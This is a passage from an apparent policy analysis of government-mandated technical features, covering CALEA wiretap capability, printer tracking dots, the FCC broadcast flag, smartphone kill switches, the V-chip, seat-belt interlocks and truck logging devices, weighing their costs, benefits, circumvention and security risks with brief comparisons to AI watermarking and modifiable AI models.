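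Congress has not replaced the January duty. Senators from both parties introduced a bill in September 2026 that would establish best practices and independent certification, but the framework would be voluntary (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

### Was the mandate to blame?

A defender of CALEA can reply that poor general security, not the mandate, caused these losses. Known flaws, default passwords and short-lived logs would also have harmed a carrier with no intercept system. We can test this reply by asking what each group of intruders could have taken if the intercept function had not existed.

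Salt Typhoon could have stolen nearly all of the call records, its largest haul, without CALEA, because carriers keep such records for billing. It is harder to judge whether the hackers needed CALEA to get the private communications, because the agencies have not explained how they obtained them. If the press reports about reconfigured routers are right, the hackers had at least one way to extract data without using the intercept systems.

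The mandate probably did make information about court-ordered surveillance less secure. Carriers would have received court orders and kept some record of them without CALEA. But CALEA let staff set up taps remotely instead of at the switch, which put the controls and the records on a network that a distant intruder could reach.

In Athens, the intercept software copied the calls. Better security might have kept the intruders out or exposed them sooner, so the defender's reply is partly right there too. The intruders were skilled enough that they might have written their own copying function if Ericsson had not supplied one. But that would have taken more work and given them more chances to make the kind of mistake that eventually led to their discovery.

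The evidence doesn't show that wiretap mandates opened these networks to attack, but it does suggest that an intercept function increases the damage an intruder can do after getting in by another route. That makes ordinary security more important for a carrier with such a function, and it makes the two explanations more compatible than they seem.

CALEA treated the wiretap function largely as something to install. The long disputes over standards, deadlines and payments were about whether a switch could produce a tap, which a carrier could settle once for each piece of equipment. Security needs continuing work because new flaws appear, staff change and attackers improve. An intercept function can override the privacy of any call and is always available, even if staff rarely use it. Its safety depends on someone having a lasting duty to limit access, check its records and fix the systems around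 it. In Athens nobody checked the wiretap function because Vodafone believed it didn't have one.

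## What did printer tracking dots achieve, and at what price?

Governments feared that colour copiers would make it easy to forge money, and they reached an understanding with manufacturers that led to tracking dots in colour printers. Congress debated CALEA in public, but no public US statute requires the dots. Schneier (2014), in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, quotes researchers who found no law or regulation that requires manufacturers to mark pages, forbids them to end the practice, or prevents them from letting customers opt out.

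### An arrangement without a law

The earliest part of the history is the least certain. Anzuoni writes in *Tracing Paper* that Japan was the first government to require traceable codes, and that the joint venture Fuji-Xerox developed the yellow dots in the mid-1980s. According to unnamed industry insiders, US officials then let manufacturers know that machines without such marks might be hard to sell in America.

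Records are better from 1993, when the central banks of the G-10, a group of rich countries, set up a committee on counterfeiting with colour copiers and scanners. Its chairman, Armand (1995), wrote to Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, about three technologies. Two would make a copier recognise a banknote and refuse to copy it. The third was a "tracing system" that let police find the specific copier a forger had used. Armand reported that the Japanese manufacturers' association had developed it "voluntarily" and that it was already operational.

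It is hard to tell how voluntary this was. The committee also thought that governments might need to ban imports of colour copiers and scanners that lacked adequate protection against counterfeiting. The association's members made all the world's colour copiers at the time, so a ban would have been a serious threat to them. Still, the members were willing to refuse some requests, and were resisting one of the two recognition technologies, which detected special fibres in banknote paper.

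The association also controlled the software for reading the code. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) sent the association's draft rules to the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting in the United States. Each country would get one master copy of the software, which only a central bank or national police headquarters could request. A named custodian would have to promise to keep a register of further copies. The stated purpose was to trace counterfeits in criminal investigations, but the draft did not require a court order.

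O'Huiginn (2016), in *Tracking dots in printers*, counts 23 countries that were receiving the software by 1998. He believes it identified only the manufacturer, so police then had to ask the manufacturer about the specific machine. However, the draft rules describe software that could identify the machine itself.

Nobody outside the arrangement knows its exact terms or whether every manufacturer joined. The Secret Service has admitted to a deal with selected manufacturers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, obtained many of the surviving documents through a freedom of information request. In a 2015 note to its *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots*, EFF said the documents suggested a secret agreement covering all major manufacturers, but it still could not confirm this.

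### How the Xerox code works

In 2005 EFF and volunteers decoded the pattern from Xerox's DocuColor printers by comparing test pages that supporters had sent in. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, the printer divides a patch of the page, about an inch by half an inch, into 15 columns and 8 rows. At each of the 120 positions it either prints a tiny yellow dot or leaves a blank, and it repeats the patch over the whole page. The yellow dots are hard to see on white paper, but they look black under blue light.

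Reading the patch takes three steps:

1. Check for errors. The top row and the leftmost column contain no data. The printer adds dots there so that every column, and every row below the top one, has an odd number of dots. If a reader misses one dot in the data, one row and one column will have an even number, and the missing dot is where they cross.
2. Turn each column into a number. The seven rows below the top one are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the reader adds up the rows that contain a dot.
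3. Match each number to its meaning, which depends on the column.

EFF published the pattern from a page it had printed at a San Francisco copy shop. Column 11 has dots in the rows worth 32, 16, 8 and 1, which add up to 57. Four is an even number, so the printer added a fifth dot in the top row. The whole patch reads as follows:

| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | Minute |
| 5 | 12 | Hour |
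| 6 | 21 | Day |
| 7 | 6 | Month |
| 8 | 5 | Year (2005) |
| 14, 13, 12, 11 | 21, 05, 28, 57 | Serial number 21052857 |

So printer 21052857 produced the page at 12:50 on 21 June 2005, by its own clock. The code does not name anyone, so investigators take the serial number to the manufacturer or distributor, whose sales records may show who bought the printer. For this page, the records would lead to the copy shop, not to the customer.

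The DocuColor code also has no secret key, so anyone who knows what the columns mean can read it. A reader can use the extra dots to detect a misreading but not a forgery, because a forger can calculate them too.

### Disclosure and decoding

The public learned about the dots in October 2004, when the Dutch journalist Wilbert de Vries reported that railway police were using them to investigate a large ticket-forging operation. A month later the magazine PC World described the American arrangement. Xerox acknowledged the marks but indicated that only the Secret Service could read them. That changed within a year, when the group announced its results in EFF's *Secret Code in Color Printers Lets Government Track You* (2005) and put a free decoder online.

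EFF also tested printers from other manufacturers and found dots on most models, but none on the Oki and Samsung machines it examined. It warned that a page without visible dots might still carry another kind of mark. Its documents mention a later system that slightly rearranges the dots a printer would print anyway.

The largest study, *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018), came from Dresden and analysed 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* reports that it found four coding systems, one of them previously unknown. All four recorded the manufacturer and serial number, and some printers added the date and time. The researchers also released software that anonymises printouts.

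According to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), some of the pages came from a German institute that had studied the dots in 2005, so the sample partly reflects older machines. Anzuoni later tried the Dresden decoder on pages from two Xerox printers. The decoder found no code on either printer's pages, although Anzuoni could see dots on at least one page under ultraviolet light. Manufacturers may have changed their codes since the study, or the study may have missed some.

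### Did the dots identify Reality Winner?

In June 2017 the FBI charged Reality Winner, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, with sending a classified report to the news site The Intercept. The site had published a scan of the report with the dots still on it, and the security researcher Rob Graham decoded them using EFF's tool. Several journalists and experts suggested that the dots had helped identify Winner.

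The court papers describe a different way of identifying Winner. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Garrick (2017) swore that the news site had sent the agency a copy of the report on 30 May. The pages looked creased, suggesting that someone had printed them and carried them out. An internal audit showed that six people had printed the report, and a check of their desk computers found that only Winner had been in email contact with the site. When Garrick interviewed her on 3 June, Winner admitted taking and mailing the report.

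The affidavit doesn't mention the dots, but Garrick stated that it left out some of what he knew, so investigators may also have read them. The dots could have shown which printer produced the pages and when, and this might have narrowed the six suspects to one. But the agency could do that from its own records, and EFF considered it "quite possible" that the dots played no role. The case is better evidence for the usefulness of ordinary computer logs than for that of hidden marks.

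### Did the dots catch counterfeiters?

The people who ran the system said it worked. Armand told Greenspan that tracing "considerably increases the likelihood" of catching counterfeiters, and the manufacturers' association wrote in 1997 that the decoding software had proved effective. Neither gave figures, and the association was asking governments to start paying for the software at the time.

Police seem to have found the system useful. According to minutes circulated by the Bank for International Settlements (1998), which provided the committee's secretary, committee members were told to report any trouble getting information from individual manufacturers. Europol, the EU's police agency, later set up a central service for decoding the marks. O'Huiginn reports that by 2007 the service was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros. If so, police had extended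 the system well beyond its original purpose.

The Dutch case also involved railway tickets rather than money, and the reports describe an investigation but no conviction. The dots had a clearer success outside police work in January 2025, when collectors used them to show that supposed Pokémon card prototypes from the 1990s were printed in 2024. The company that had certified the cards as authentic asked owners to return them.

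These sources don't include a count of counterfeiters caught through the dots, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured. The method works only after somebody has found a forgery, and sales records lead to the printer's buyer, who may not be the forger. EFF also knows of no ordinary inkjet, or other printer without laser or similar technology, that deliberately marks pages with its serial number.

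The financial cost was low. The association had paid for all the decoding software up to 1997, and it budgeted ¥29 million (roughly $240,000 at the time) for the next six years. That excludes the cost of adding the dots to each machine, which was probably small because a colour printer already has yellow toner and a serial number. By comparison, the US government spent about $450 million on software licences for CALEA.

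### Banknote detection in software

The central banks also wanted to stop people from copying notes on home computers. In June 1998 the American company Digimarc showed their committee a hidden mark that software could recognise when someone scanned a banknote, opened the image or printed it. Members liked the idea but were unsure how well the software would resist hacking and how quickly companies would adopt it. They provisionally budgeted $1.5 million for the later stages of the research.

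In January 2004 Adobe acknowledged that its image editor Photoshop contained a banknote detector. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that the central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise it. The *List of Documents Produced to EFF FOIA Request* includes a Federal Reserve email from that week titled "Cat's out of the bag". According to the Route Fifty article, other imaging programs and many digital colour copiers also used the technology.

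GIMP, a free, open source image editor, does not include the detector. If its developers added one, any programmer could remove it and share the altered version. People can therefore avoid Photoshop's detector without technical skill by using a different program, though a copier or printer may still block the job. The detector can still be useful against people who would forge a note on impulse. Armand's committee had made a similar argument for its copier technologies, which it expected to guard against "casual" counterfeiting.

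The dots are much harder to avoid because they come from the hardware. In one Xerox model, according to FindLaw's *Printers and Privacy*, a chip produces them, and a user apparently cannot remove it without breaking the machine. Very few people could build their own colour laser printer, whereas anyone can download another image editor. A watermark in AI output is similarly hard to avoid if the provider runs the model, but much easier if users run it themselves.

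### The price of secrecy

Secrecy had a practical purpose. Armand's committee warned that people might get around one of its banknote recognition systems if they learned what the mark on the notes was for. The same reasoning applies to tracing, since a forger who doesn't know about the dots won't try to avoid them.

Secrecy protected the dots for about two decades, but manufacturers kept using them after they became public, even though no law required it. The forged Pokémon cards had dots printed in 2024, twenty years after the first press reports. Customers had few alternatives, and most probably never noticed the dots or didn't care.

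The secrecy left buyers with no notice, no rules on who could trace a page and no remedy if someone misused the information. Peter Crean, a Xerox researcher, told EFF that the company handled each Secret Service request individually and identified machines only for suspected forgeries of currency. The Secret Service likewise said that it used the marks only in counterfeiting investigations. Both may have described their practices honestly, but no law held either of them to those practices. The Dutch police were already using the marks on railway tickets.

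EFF mainly feared that governments would trace people who wrote anonymous political pamphlets, but it did not document a case. This is only slightly reassuring, because anyone the police traced in secret would have had no way of finding out.

Official criticism changed little. EDRi, a European digital rights group, reports that a Dutch minister agreed manufacturers should tell customers about the marks but did not require them to. According to Anzuoni, the EU's justice commissioner said in 2008 that such tracking might violate the right to privacy.

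The dots were also hard to challenge because no law required them. When the FCC expanded what carriers had to provide under CALEA, privacy groups challenged the published order in court and won a partial victory. Printer owners had no such order to challenge, and until 2004 most of them did not know the dots existed.

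## Why did the broadcast flag never take effect?

The broadcast flag never took effect because libraries and consumer groups challenged the FCC's rule in court and won on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply. The FCC had adopted the rule in November 2003 after receiving thousands of comments, which gave opponents a published order to challenge that printer owners did not have.

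### The problem studios described

American stations broadcast digital television without encryption, so that anyone with an aerial and a tuner could watch. Digital copies lose little or no quality, so film studios and broadcasters feared that viewers would record programmes in high definition and put them on the internet, which would reduce the owners' earnings from repeats and foreign sales. The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), the order that created the rule, summarises their case, including their warning that without protection they would move their best programmes to pay television.

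CBS made the most specific threat. TV Tech's *CBS Will Pull HD Without Broadcast Flag* quotes a filing in which Viacom, then CBS's owner, said the network would not broadcast in high definition in the 2003–04 season unless a flag rule was in force by the summer of 2003. At the time, CBS broadcast 24 hours of high-definition programmes a week, more than any other network.

Critics thought mass copying was a remote danger. One told the FCC that uploading an hour of high-definition television could take four days on an ordinary broadband connection. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the download would take 10 to 15 hours. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the studios' trade body, replied that within a few years downloading a high-definition film would take less time than watching it. The FCC accepted that mass copying was "not imminent" but wanted to act before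 millions of people owned receivers with no protection.

### A marker that every receiver had to obey

The flag was a few bits of data sent with a programme. It didn't scramble the picture, so a receiver that ignored the flag would work as usual and could pass the programme on to any other device. The scheme therefore depended on every new receiver checking for the flag and obeying it.

The check involved the demodulator, the component that turns a radio signal into a stream of digital data. If a receiver found the flag, or had not yet looked for it, it could release the programme only in certain ways:

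- through an analogue output
- through a digital output with a protection technology that the FCC had approved
- from a computer to an unprotected display connection, at no more than about 350,000 pixels per frame, well below high definition
- as a modulated signal, like a broadcast, that still contained the flag
- as a digital recording that only the same receiver could play, or that used an approved recording method.

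The FCC stressed that viewers could still copy programmes for themselves and that it wanted to stop only "indiscriminate" redistribution. But it conceded that a DVD recorded on a compliant device would not play on existing DVD players.

Stations could decide which programmes to flag. Commissioners Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein dissented in part because this let stations flag news and out-of-copyright works. Adelstein gave the example of a parent emailing relatives a local news clip of a child receiving an award. Both also wanted the FCC to commit to considering viewers' privacy when it approved technologies.

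### What manufacturers had to do

The rule covered any device, including a personal computer, that was built on or after 1 July 2005 and had a tuner that could receive over-the-air digital television. A company could sell a separate demodulator only to a buyer who had promised in writing to put it in a compliant product or to resell it under the same condition. TV Tech's *The Impact of the FCC's Broadcast Flag on Demodulation* described it as surprising that the order had no specific exemption for professional or test equipment.

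Manufacturers also had to make the protection hard to defeat. The MPAA and five electronics companies proposed detailed "robustness" rules that would have required it to withstand experts. A coalition of computer companies argued that it should only have to withstand ordinary users, and the FCC agreed. The FCC's standard required that the protection could not be defeated "merely by an ordinary user using generally-available tools or equipment". These tools included screwdrivers, soldering irons, and the debuggers and decompilers that programmers use to analyze software. They did not include tools made specifically to bypass the protection.

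The FCC still had to decide who would approve the digital outputs. Under the MPAA's proposal, a technology could qualify if three major studios or broadcasters, including at least two studios, used or approved it. The FCC refused to give one industry that much control. Under its interim procedure, a developer would submit a technology, opponents would have 20 days to object, and the developer would have 10 days to reply. The FCC expected to decide within another 90 days, after considering factors such as security, licence fees and the effect on viewers.

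### What would it have cost?

The order contains no dollar estimate of the flag's cost from either side. The MPAA said the flag would add little or nothing to the price of a receiver, because manufacturers could reuse the protection they already built in for pay television. Among manufacturers, Zenith expected a "very small" cost, and Thomson expected "very little" as long as the FCC approved existing technologies. Opponents, including Veridian, which favoured encryption, argued that the extra technology would unfairly burden consumers.

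The FCC concluded that the cost to small manufacturers would be "de minimis", citing only the MPAA. In the CALEA dispute, it had at least collected revenue forecasts from five manufacturers. The estimate was probably still about right for the hardware, since Thomson and Zenith would have had to pay for it. But it left out approval delays, recordings that older players couldn't read, and products that nobody would develop because the rule made them too difficult.

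Some manufacturers spent money to comply with a rule that never took effect. Television sets from Thomson's joint venture TTE had complied for more than a year when the rule was struck down, according to TWICE, a consumer electronics trade publication.

### Why open-source receivers were the hard case

The flag had several known gaps. People could record from the analogue output and convert the recording back to digital. Tuners built before the deadline would not respond to the flag, and owners could resell them. Importers had to comply, but American factories could still make non-compliant tuners for export, and a tuner that someone privately brought back to the United States would have worked. Critics also said that someone with some technical skill could build a non-compliant receiver fairly easily.

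The FCC answered that the flag only needed to be a "speed bump". It pointed out that hackers had already broken the copy protection on DVDs, yet studios that used it had earned a record $11.6 billion from DVD sales and rentals in a year. The MPAA similarly argued that hacking a receiver would disable the protection on only that device.

The MPAA's argument is weak for a rule aimed at sharing over the internet. One person with an unprotected copy can upload it, and everyone else can then download it without modifying their own receivers. The DVD example is also ambiguous, because it shows that studios can prosper with imperfect protection, but they might have done just as well with none.

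Open-source software posed a more basic problem. A computer with suitable radio hardware can do the demodulator's work in software. If that software is open source, a programmer could remove the flag check as easily as they could remove a banknote detector from GIMP, and ordinary users could simply download the altered version. To resist this, the developers would have had to lock or hide their code, which would then no longer have been open source.

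EFF asked the FCC to exempt software demodulators to avoid discouraging this kind of development. Other advocacy groups warned that the MPAA's robustness rules would impede open-source work generally. The FCC did not grant the exemption. It wanted the rule to cover every device with a tuner because it feared that arbitrary distinctions would defeat the scheme. But it had also promoted software radio as an important innovation, so it asked for more comments on how the flag and open-source receivers could coexist. Copps urged his colleagues not to "chill" such software.

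An exemption for software that users could modify would have given anyone with a computer and the right hardware a legal way around the flag. Without one, developers who had no interest in piracy would probably have had to stop distributing their programs. The FCC set a deadline for everyone and postponed the decision on an exemption. AI models that anyone can modify raise the same dilemma.

### The court's decision

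Nine organisations challenged the rule. One of them, the digital rights group Public Knowledge, lists the others as EFF, Consumers Union, the Consumer Federation of America and five library associations. They argued that the FCC had no authority to impose the rule, that it conflicted with copyright law, and that the FCC had not properly justified its decision.

The challengers first had to show standing, meaning that the rule would probably harm at least one of their members in a concrete way. The FCC didn't dispute this, but the MPAA, which had joined the case on the FCC's side, did. After the hearing the judges asked for more evidence, and the challengers submitted 13 affidavits. One came from Peggy Hoon, a librarian at North Carolina State University, whose library was helping a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show online, behind a password, for a distance-learning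 course. The flag would probably have prevented this lawful use. The MPAA replied that any harm would result from manufacturers' failure to offer suitable approved devices, not from the rule. The judges called this argument "specious" and found Hoon's affidavit sufficient for the case to proceed.

In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (Edwards, 2005), the D.C. Circuit then decided the case solely on whether the FCC had the authority to require the flag. No statute expressly gave it that authority, so the FCC had relied on its "ancillary" jurisdiction, an implied power to support its other duties. The FCC can use this power only if the subject falls within its general jurisdiction over communication by wire or radio and the rule is reasonably related to a duty Congress has given it.

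The rule failed the first condition because the flag only limited what a device could do with a programme after receiving the broadcast. The FCC pointed out that the law defines radio communication to include "apparatus" for receiving it. The judges replied that the definition covers only apparatus "incidental to" a transmission, so it gives the FCC no general power over a device when it isn't taking part in one.

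The FCC's case was also weaker because it had not claimed such a power in more than seventy years. In 1962 Congress passed a law specifically to let the FCC require that television sets adequately receive every channel, and in 1982 it passed another to let the FCC set standards for how well household electronics resist radio interference. Neither law would have been necessary if the FCC already had general power over receivers.

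The court vacated the requirement without ruling on the copyright argument or the quality of the FCC's reasoning. Congress could therefore have restored the flag by passing a law. The FCC had a stronger position when it extended CALEA to broadband because it could cite a statute about wiretap capability, and the courts upheld that extension in 2006. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy voted for the flag but wrote that she had doubted the FCC's jurisdiction and hoped any court review would come before the rule took effect.

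### Did studios withhold their programmes?

The FCC had adopted the rule because it believed that programme owners would otherwise keep their best work off free television. When the court struck down the rule, it created an unusual chance to test this case for a mandate.

Next TV's *CBS Won't Pull HDTV Programming* reports that CBS had already dropped its threat to pull HDTV programming once, in 2003, on the same day the chairmen of two congressional panels wrote to ask it to reconsider. No flag rule existed yet. This is only weak evidence that the threat was empty, because CBS said it still hoped the FCC would act and the two chairmen promised to help.

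The years after the ruling are better evidence. TV Tech's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag* quotes Eddie Fritts, president of the National Association of Broadcasters, warning that viewers might lose "the very best programming" on local television, but they didn't lose it. TV Tech's *DTV Arrives With No Flag* quotes EFF's Seth Schoen, who wrote as the country completed its switch to digital television in 2009 that the threats had "all fallen flat". CBS was broadcasting dozens of popular programmes in high definition that week, including *CSI* and *Survivor*, and the other major networks were doing the same. EFF had fought the rule, but anyone with a television could check this claim.

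The networks had good reasons to keep broadcasting in high definition. Advertisers paid for large audiences, and a network that dropped it would have given viewers a reason to watch its rivals. Shortly before the ruling, Blog Maverick (2005), a blog that opposed the flag, suggested that the threat to abandon high definition made more sense when sets were expensive and buyers needed a reason to get one.

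The mandate was justified by a prediction that programmes would disappear from free television, but that did not happen on a significant scale. The FCC had treated uniform warnings from companies that wanted the rule as strong evidence, although those companies had an incentive to exaggerate. Online copying may still have cost studios money, and some films may have gone to pay television because of it. Some manufacturers also obeyed the flag voluntarily, which may have reassured the studios a little.

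Voluntary compliance also had a drawback. TV Tech's *NBC inadvertently uses broadcast flag to limit recording* describes how, three years after the ruling, Microsoft's Windows Media Center stopped people from recording flagged programmes. Microsoft said it was following FCC rules, but the court had struck those rules down, and the FCC had promised that they would never prevent home recording.

### From Congress to private encryption

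Supporters of the flag turned to Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on whether to give the FCC the power it lacked. The chairman recalled there that he and other senators had originally asked the agency to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television* (2007) describes the main proposal, the Digital Content Protection Act of 2006, which would have expressly authorised a flag rule. The act appeared in two larger bills, but Congress enacted neither version.

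Broadcasters have since found a method that needs no mandate. They are introducing ATSC 3.0, a newer transmission standard marketed as NextGen TV, and some stations encrypt the signals that use it. A receiver can ignore a flag and still show the programme, but it cannot show an encrypted programme without the right key. Manufacturers therefore have to accept the encryption scheme's terms if they want their products to show these programmes.

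In 2003 the FCC rejected encryption, mainly because it would take time to develop and would make existing receivers useless. The second objection is weaker for ATSC 3.0, since viewers need a new tuner for it anyway. But encryption is a bigger obstacle for open-source receivers than the flag would have been, because a program that anyone can read cannot easily keep a key secret, and its developers can't simply ignore encryption as they could have ignored a flag.

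The main public dispute in 2026 has been about emergency alerts. In June the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority, which oversees the encryption, rejected station owner Weigel Broadcasting's claim that NextGen TV threatens the alert system. It blamed the way two devices had implemented the protection, as Winslow reported in *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS* (2026). The tuner maker SiliconDust then asked the FCC to have stations lift encryption during a nationwide alert test so that everyone could receive it. SiliconDust argued that stations had the time and means to do so, according to Kurz's *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test* (2026). The AWARN Alliance, an industry group that promotes emergency alerts over the new standard, called the request "inappropriate", according to Kurz's *AWARN* (2026). Radio & Television Business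 Report's *Silicondust* (2026) found that three services dropped their encryption for the test and most of the others kept it.

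## Do other mandated features tell a different story?

Four other American cases offer a partial check on the record of CALEA, the printer dots and the broadcast flag: anti-theft locks in smartphones, the V-chip in televisions, an ignition interlock that made drivers fasten their seat belts, and electronic logging devices in trucks. All four have some published measurements, unlike the printer dots.

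### Smartphone locks

California requires every smartphone made since July 2015 and sold in the state to have a lock that the owner can trigger remotely after a theft, making it useless to anyone else. Morgan Lewis' *California's New Kill Switch Law Targets Smartphone Thieves* (2014) explains that owners may turn the feature off. Under the bill, sellers could be fined up to $2,500 per phone, according to Fortune's *Is a mandatory kill switch the solution to smartphone theft?* (2014).

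Smartphone robberies in San Francisco fell 27%, from 2,368 in 2013 to 1,728 in 2014, according to the local news site SFBay. MacSurfer's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers* later reported a 50% fall in thefts since 2013. The city's district attorney, George Gascón, credited the law, which he had sponsored.

But the 2014 drop came before the law applied. Apple added its lock in autumn 2013 and Android followed in early 2014, according to Government Technology's *Smartphone Kill Switch Law Effective in California July 1*. The article also reports a 40% fall in London, where Californian law doesn't apply. These voluntary locks are the main confounding factor.

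The San Francisco figures are good evidence that the locks themselves worked. Robberies of iPhones fell from 1,559 to 936, while robberies of all other phones barely changed, from 809 to 792. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can 'kill switch' laws stop the rise in phone theft?* adds that robberies of Samsung phones, which had no such lock yet, rose by 12% in the months after Apple introduced its lock. Some thieves had apparently switched to Samsung phones.

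The evidence for the mandate is weaker. Gascón also co-chaired a campaign for anti-theft technology, and the threat of a law may have hurried some manufacturers. The law covered any company that had not volunteered. But phone makers also had a commercial reason to offer a feature customers wanted, and the theft figures don't show whether they acted for that reason or because of political pressure.

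### The V-chip

Because of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more had to contain a V-chip from January 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service, each programme arrives with a code for its rating, and the chip blocks the ratings a parent has selected after entering a password. The design resembles that of the broadcast flag, but Congress had legislated for the V-chip, and the chip blocks nothing until a parent sets it up.

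Few parents used the V-chip. In a survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation (2001), a health policy research group, 40% of parents owned a television with a V-chip. Of those owners, 17%, or 7% of all parents, used it to block sexual or violent programmes.

One reason was that 53% of the parents who owned a V-chip didn't know they had one, according to Next TV's *Ratings top V-chips as screens*. If none of those parents used it, about 36% of the owners who did know were using it, a higher share than among owners overall. The survey took place only a year and a half after the chip's introduction, so it can't show how use changed later.

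The main confounding factor is that parents had other ways to control what their children watched. Technology Liberation Front's *Distorting numbers in the debate over parental controls* (2007) argues that low use doesn't make the chip a failure, because many families rely on household rules. It cites another Kaiser survey, in which 85% of parents who let their infants and preschoolers watch television had rules about what the children could watch. More than half of the parents in the 2001 survey had also used the ratings to choose programmes, which doesn't require the chip.

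### The seat-belt interlock

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, wanted cars to protect people automatically, for example with air bags. While it waited for that technology, it let manufacturers install a buzzer and a warning light instead. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of the evidence, describes how drivers silenced the buzzer by fastening the seat belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it.

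NHTSA responded with a stricter rule. From 15 August 1973, new cars needed an interlock that let the engine start only if the driver was seated and the front belts were latched or pulled out more than four inches.

The interlock raised belt use sharply at first. Observers at 138 sites in six urban areas found 59% of drivers wearing belts in 1974-model cars, compared with 28% in 1973 models with buzzers. NHTSA's survey of 19 cities found 67% and 28%.

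The main confounding factor is how new the cars were. Many owners later disconnected or bypassed the interlock, so the early surveys overstate its lasting effect. In *Auto Seat Belts*, a hostile commentary of the time, Schlafly, who had bypassed the interlock, cites an insurance institute's finding that 41% of drivers of 1974 models had done the same.

Owners seem to have broken no federal rule by doing this. Dyson (1974) explained in *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter from NHTSA to a congressman, that the interlock standard applied only to new vehicles. A complaint in NHTSA's files concerns a company that sold ways to defeat the system. Faulty interlocks added to the annoyance. Bobit (1973) complained in *Ed Bobit's Publisher's Page*, a trade magazine column, that they were "raising havoc" with deliveries of the new models.

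NHTSA had some warning of problems with the interlock. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that the agency had funded before the rule, and that study used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips in cars with the interlock and on about 50% in cars with only a buzzer and light, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third of drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

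Congress banned the interlock requirement in *Public Law 93-492*, dated 27 October 1974, a little over fourteen months after the rule took effect. President Ford called the interlock's goal "laudable" but the system itself "intensely unpopular" (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1974).

After the backlash against the seat-belt interlock, Congress banned continuous buzzers as well, so NHTSA fell back on a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the eight-second version wore their belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. National belt use reached 75% in 2002, largely because states required drivers to wear belts and police enforced those laws. Regulating drivers' behavior worked after regulating the car's design had failed, although belts had also become more comfortable by then.

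### Truck logging devices

US law generally lets truckers drive up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day and then requires at least 10 hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all heavy trucks have needed an electronic logging device. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

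Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this with data from millions of roadside inspections. Most large carriers had installed the devices years before the mandate, so it changed little for them. They compared eight of these large carriers with small ones before and after the mandate. If the devices prevented crashes, small carriers should have improved relative to large ones.

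University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the working-hours rules after the devices became mandatory. But their violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large carriers and may have increased.

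The researchers attribute this to pay, since most of these drivers earn more when they deliver more. Once the device recorded their hours, drivers could no longer hide extra ones. They could protect their income only by driving faster, which broke rules the device didn't monitor.

Freight demand is the main confounding factor, because small carriers may have had more crashes simply by driving more miles in 2018. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that adjusting for total freight volume and the number of registered carriers did not change the researchers' conclusion. But neither measure shows how many miles small carriers drove, and the data end in September 2018, five months after strict enforcement began. A second study, by Elking (2022), also found that the mandate did not reduce road deaths. The evidence therefore still does not show the safety benefit that justified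 the rule, even though the devices improved compliance.

Tampering may explain part of this. FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) covers a three-day check across North America in May 2026. In 53,271 driver inspections, officers issued 146 orders taking drivers off the road for tampering with a device and 266 for false records. Together, these were less than 1% of inspections, but the organisers had announced in advance that they would look for tampering. CDLLife's *Expect extra scrutiny on ELD tampering and load securement during Roadcheck 2026* gives 58,382 violations for false records across the country in 2025, though some inaccurate records are honest mistakes.

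According to the federal trucking regulator, some manufacturers of electronic logging devices (ELDs) helped drivers cheat. On 12 November 2026 it announced the removal of 133 devices from its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a support line that carriers could allegedly call to erase driving time while their trucks were on the road. Other logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph, which made the driving time look shorter.

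Manufacturers certify their own devices, so a fraudulent product can be registered without an outside test. Removing it may not solve the problem, because dozens of registered devices may use the same software, according to researchers' findings reported by Wilkens (2026) in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*.

Inspectors have found that carriers cited for tampering with electronic logging devices (ELDs) had a crash rate 55.7% higher than other carriers (Lockridge 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*). This doesn't show that honest logs would have prevented the crashes, because a company that falsifies its records may also neglect its brakes.

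The devices also created new kinds of access for attackers and employers. Colorado State University's *Researchers highlight potential cybersecurity threats to trucking industry, supply chain* (2024) describes how attackers could wirelessly manipulate some of them and interfere with the truck. The mandate required no security precautions at the time. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that companies that had to buy the devices anyway began using them to collect data on drivers' performance.

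### Seven cases side by side

| Feature | Does the user benefit? | Can the user remove it? | Do products without it stay available? | Does it create access outsiders want? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
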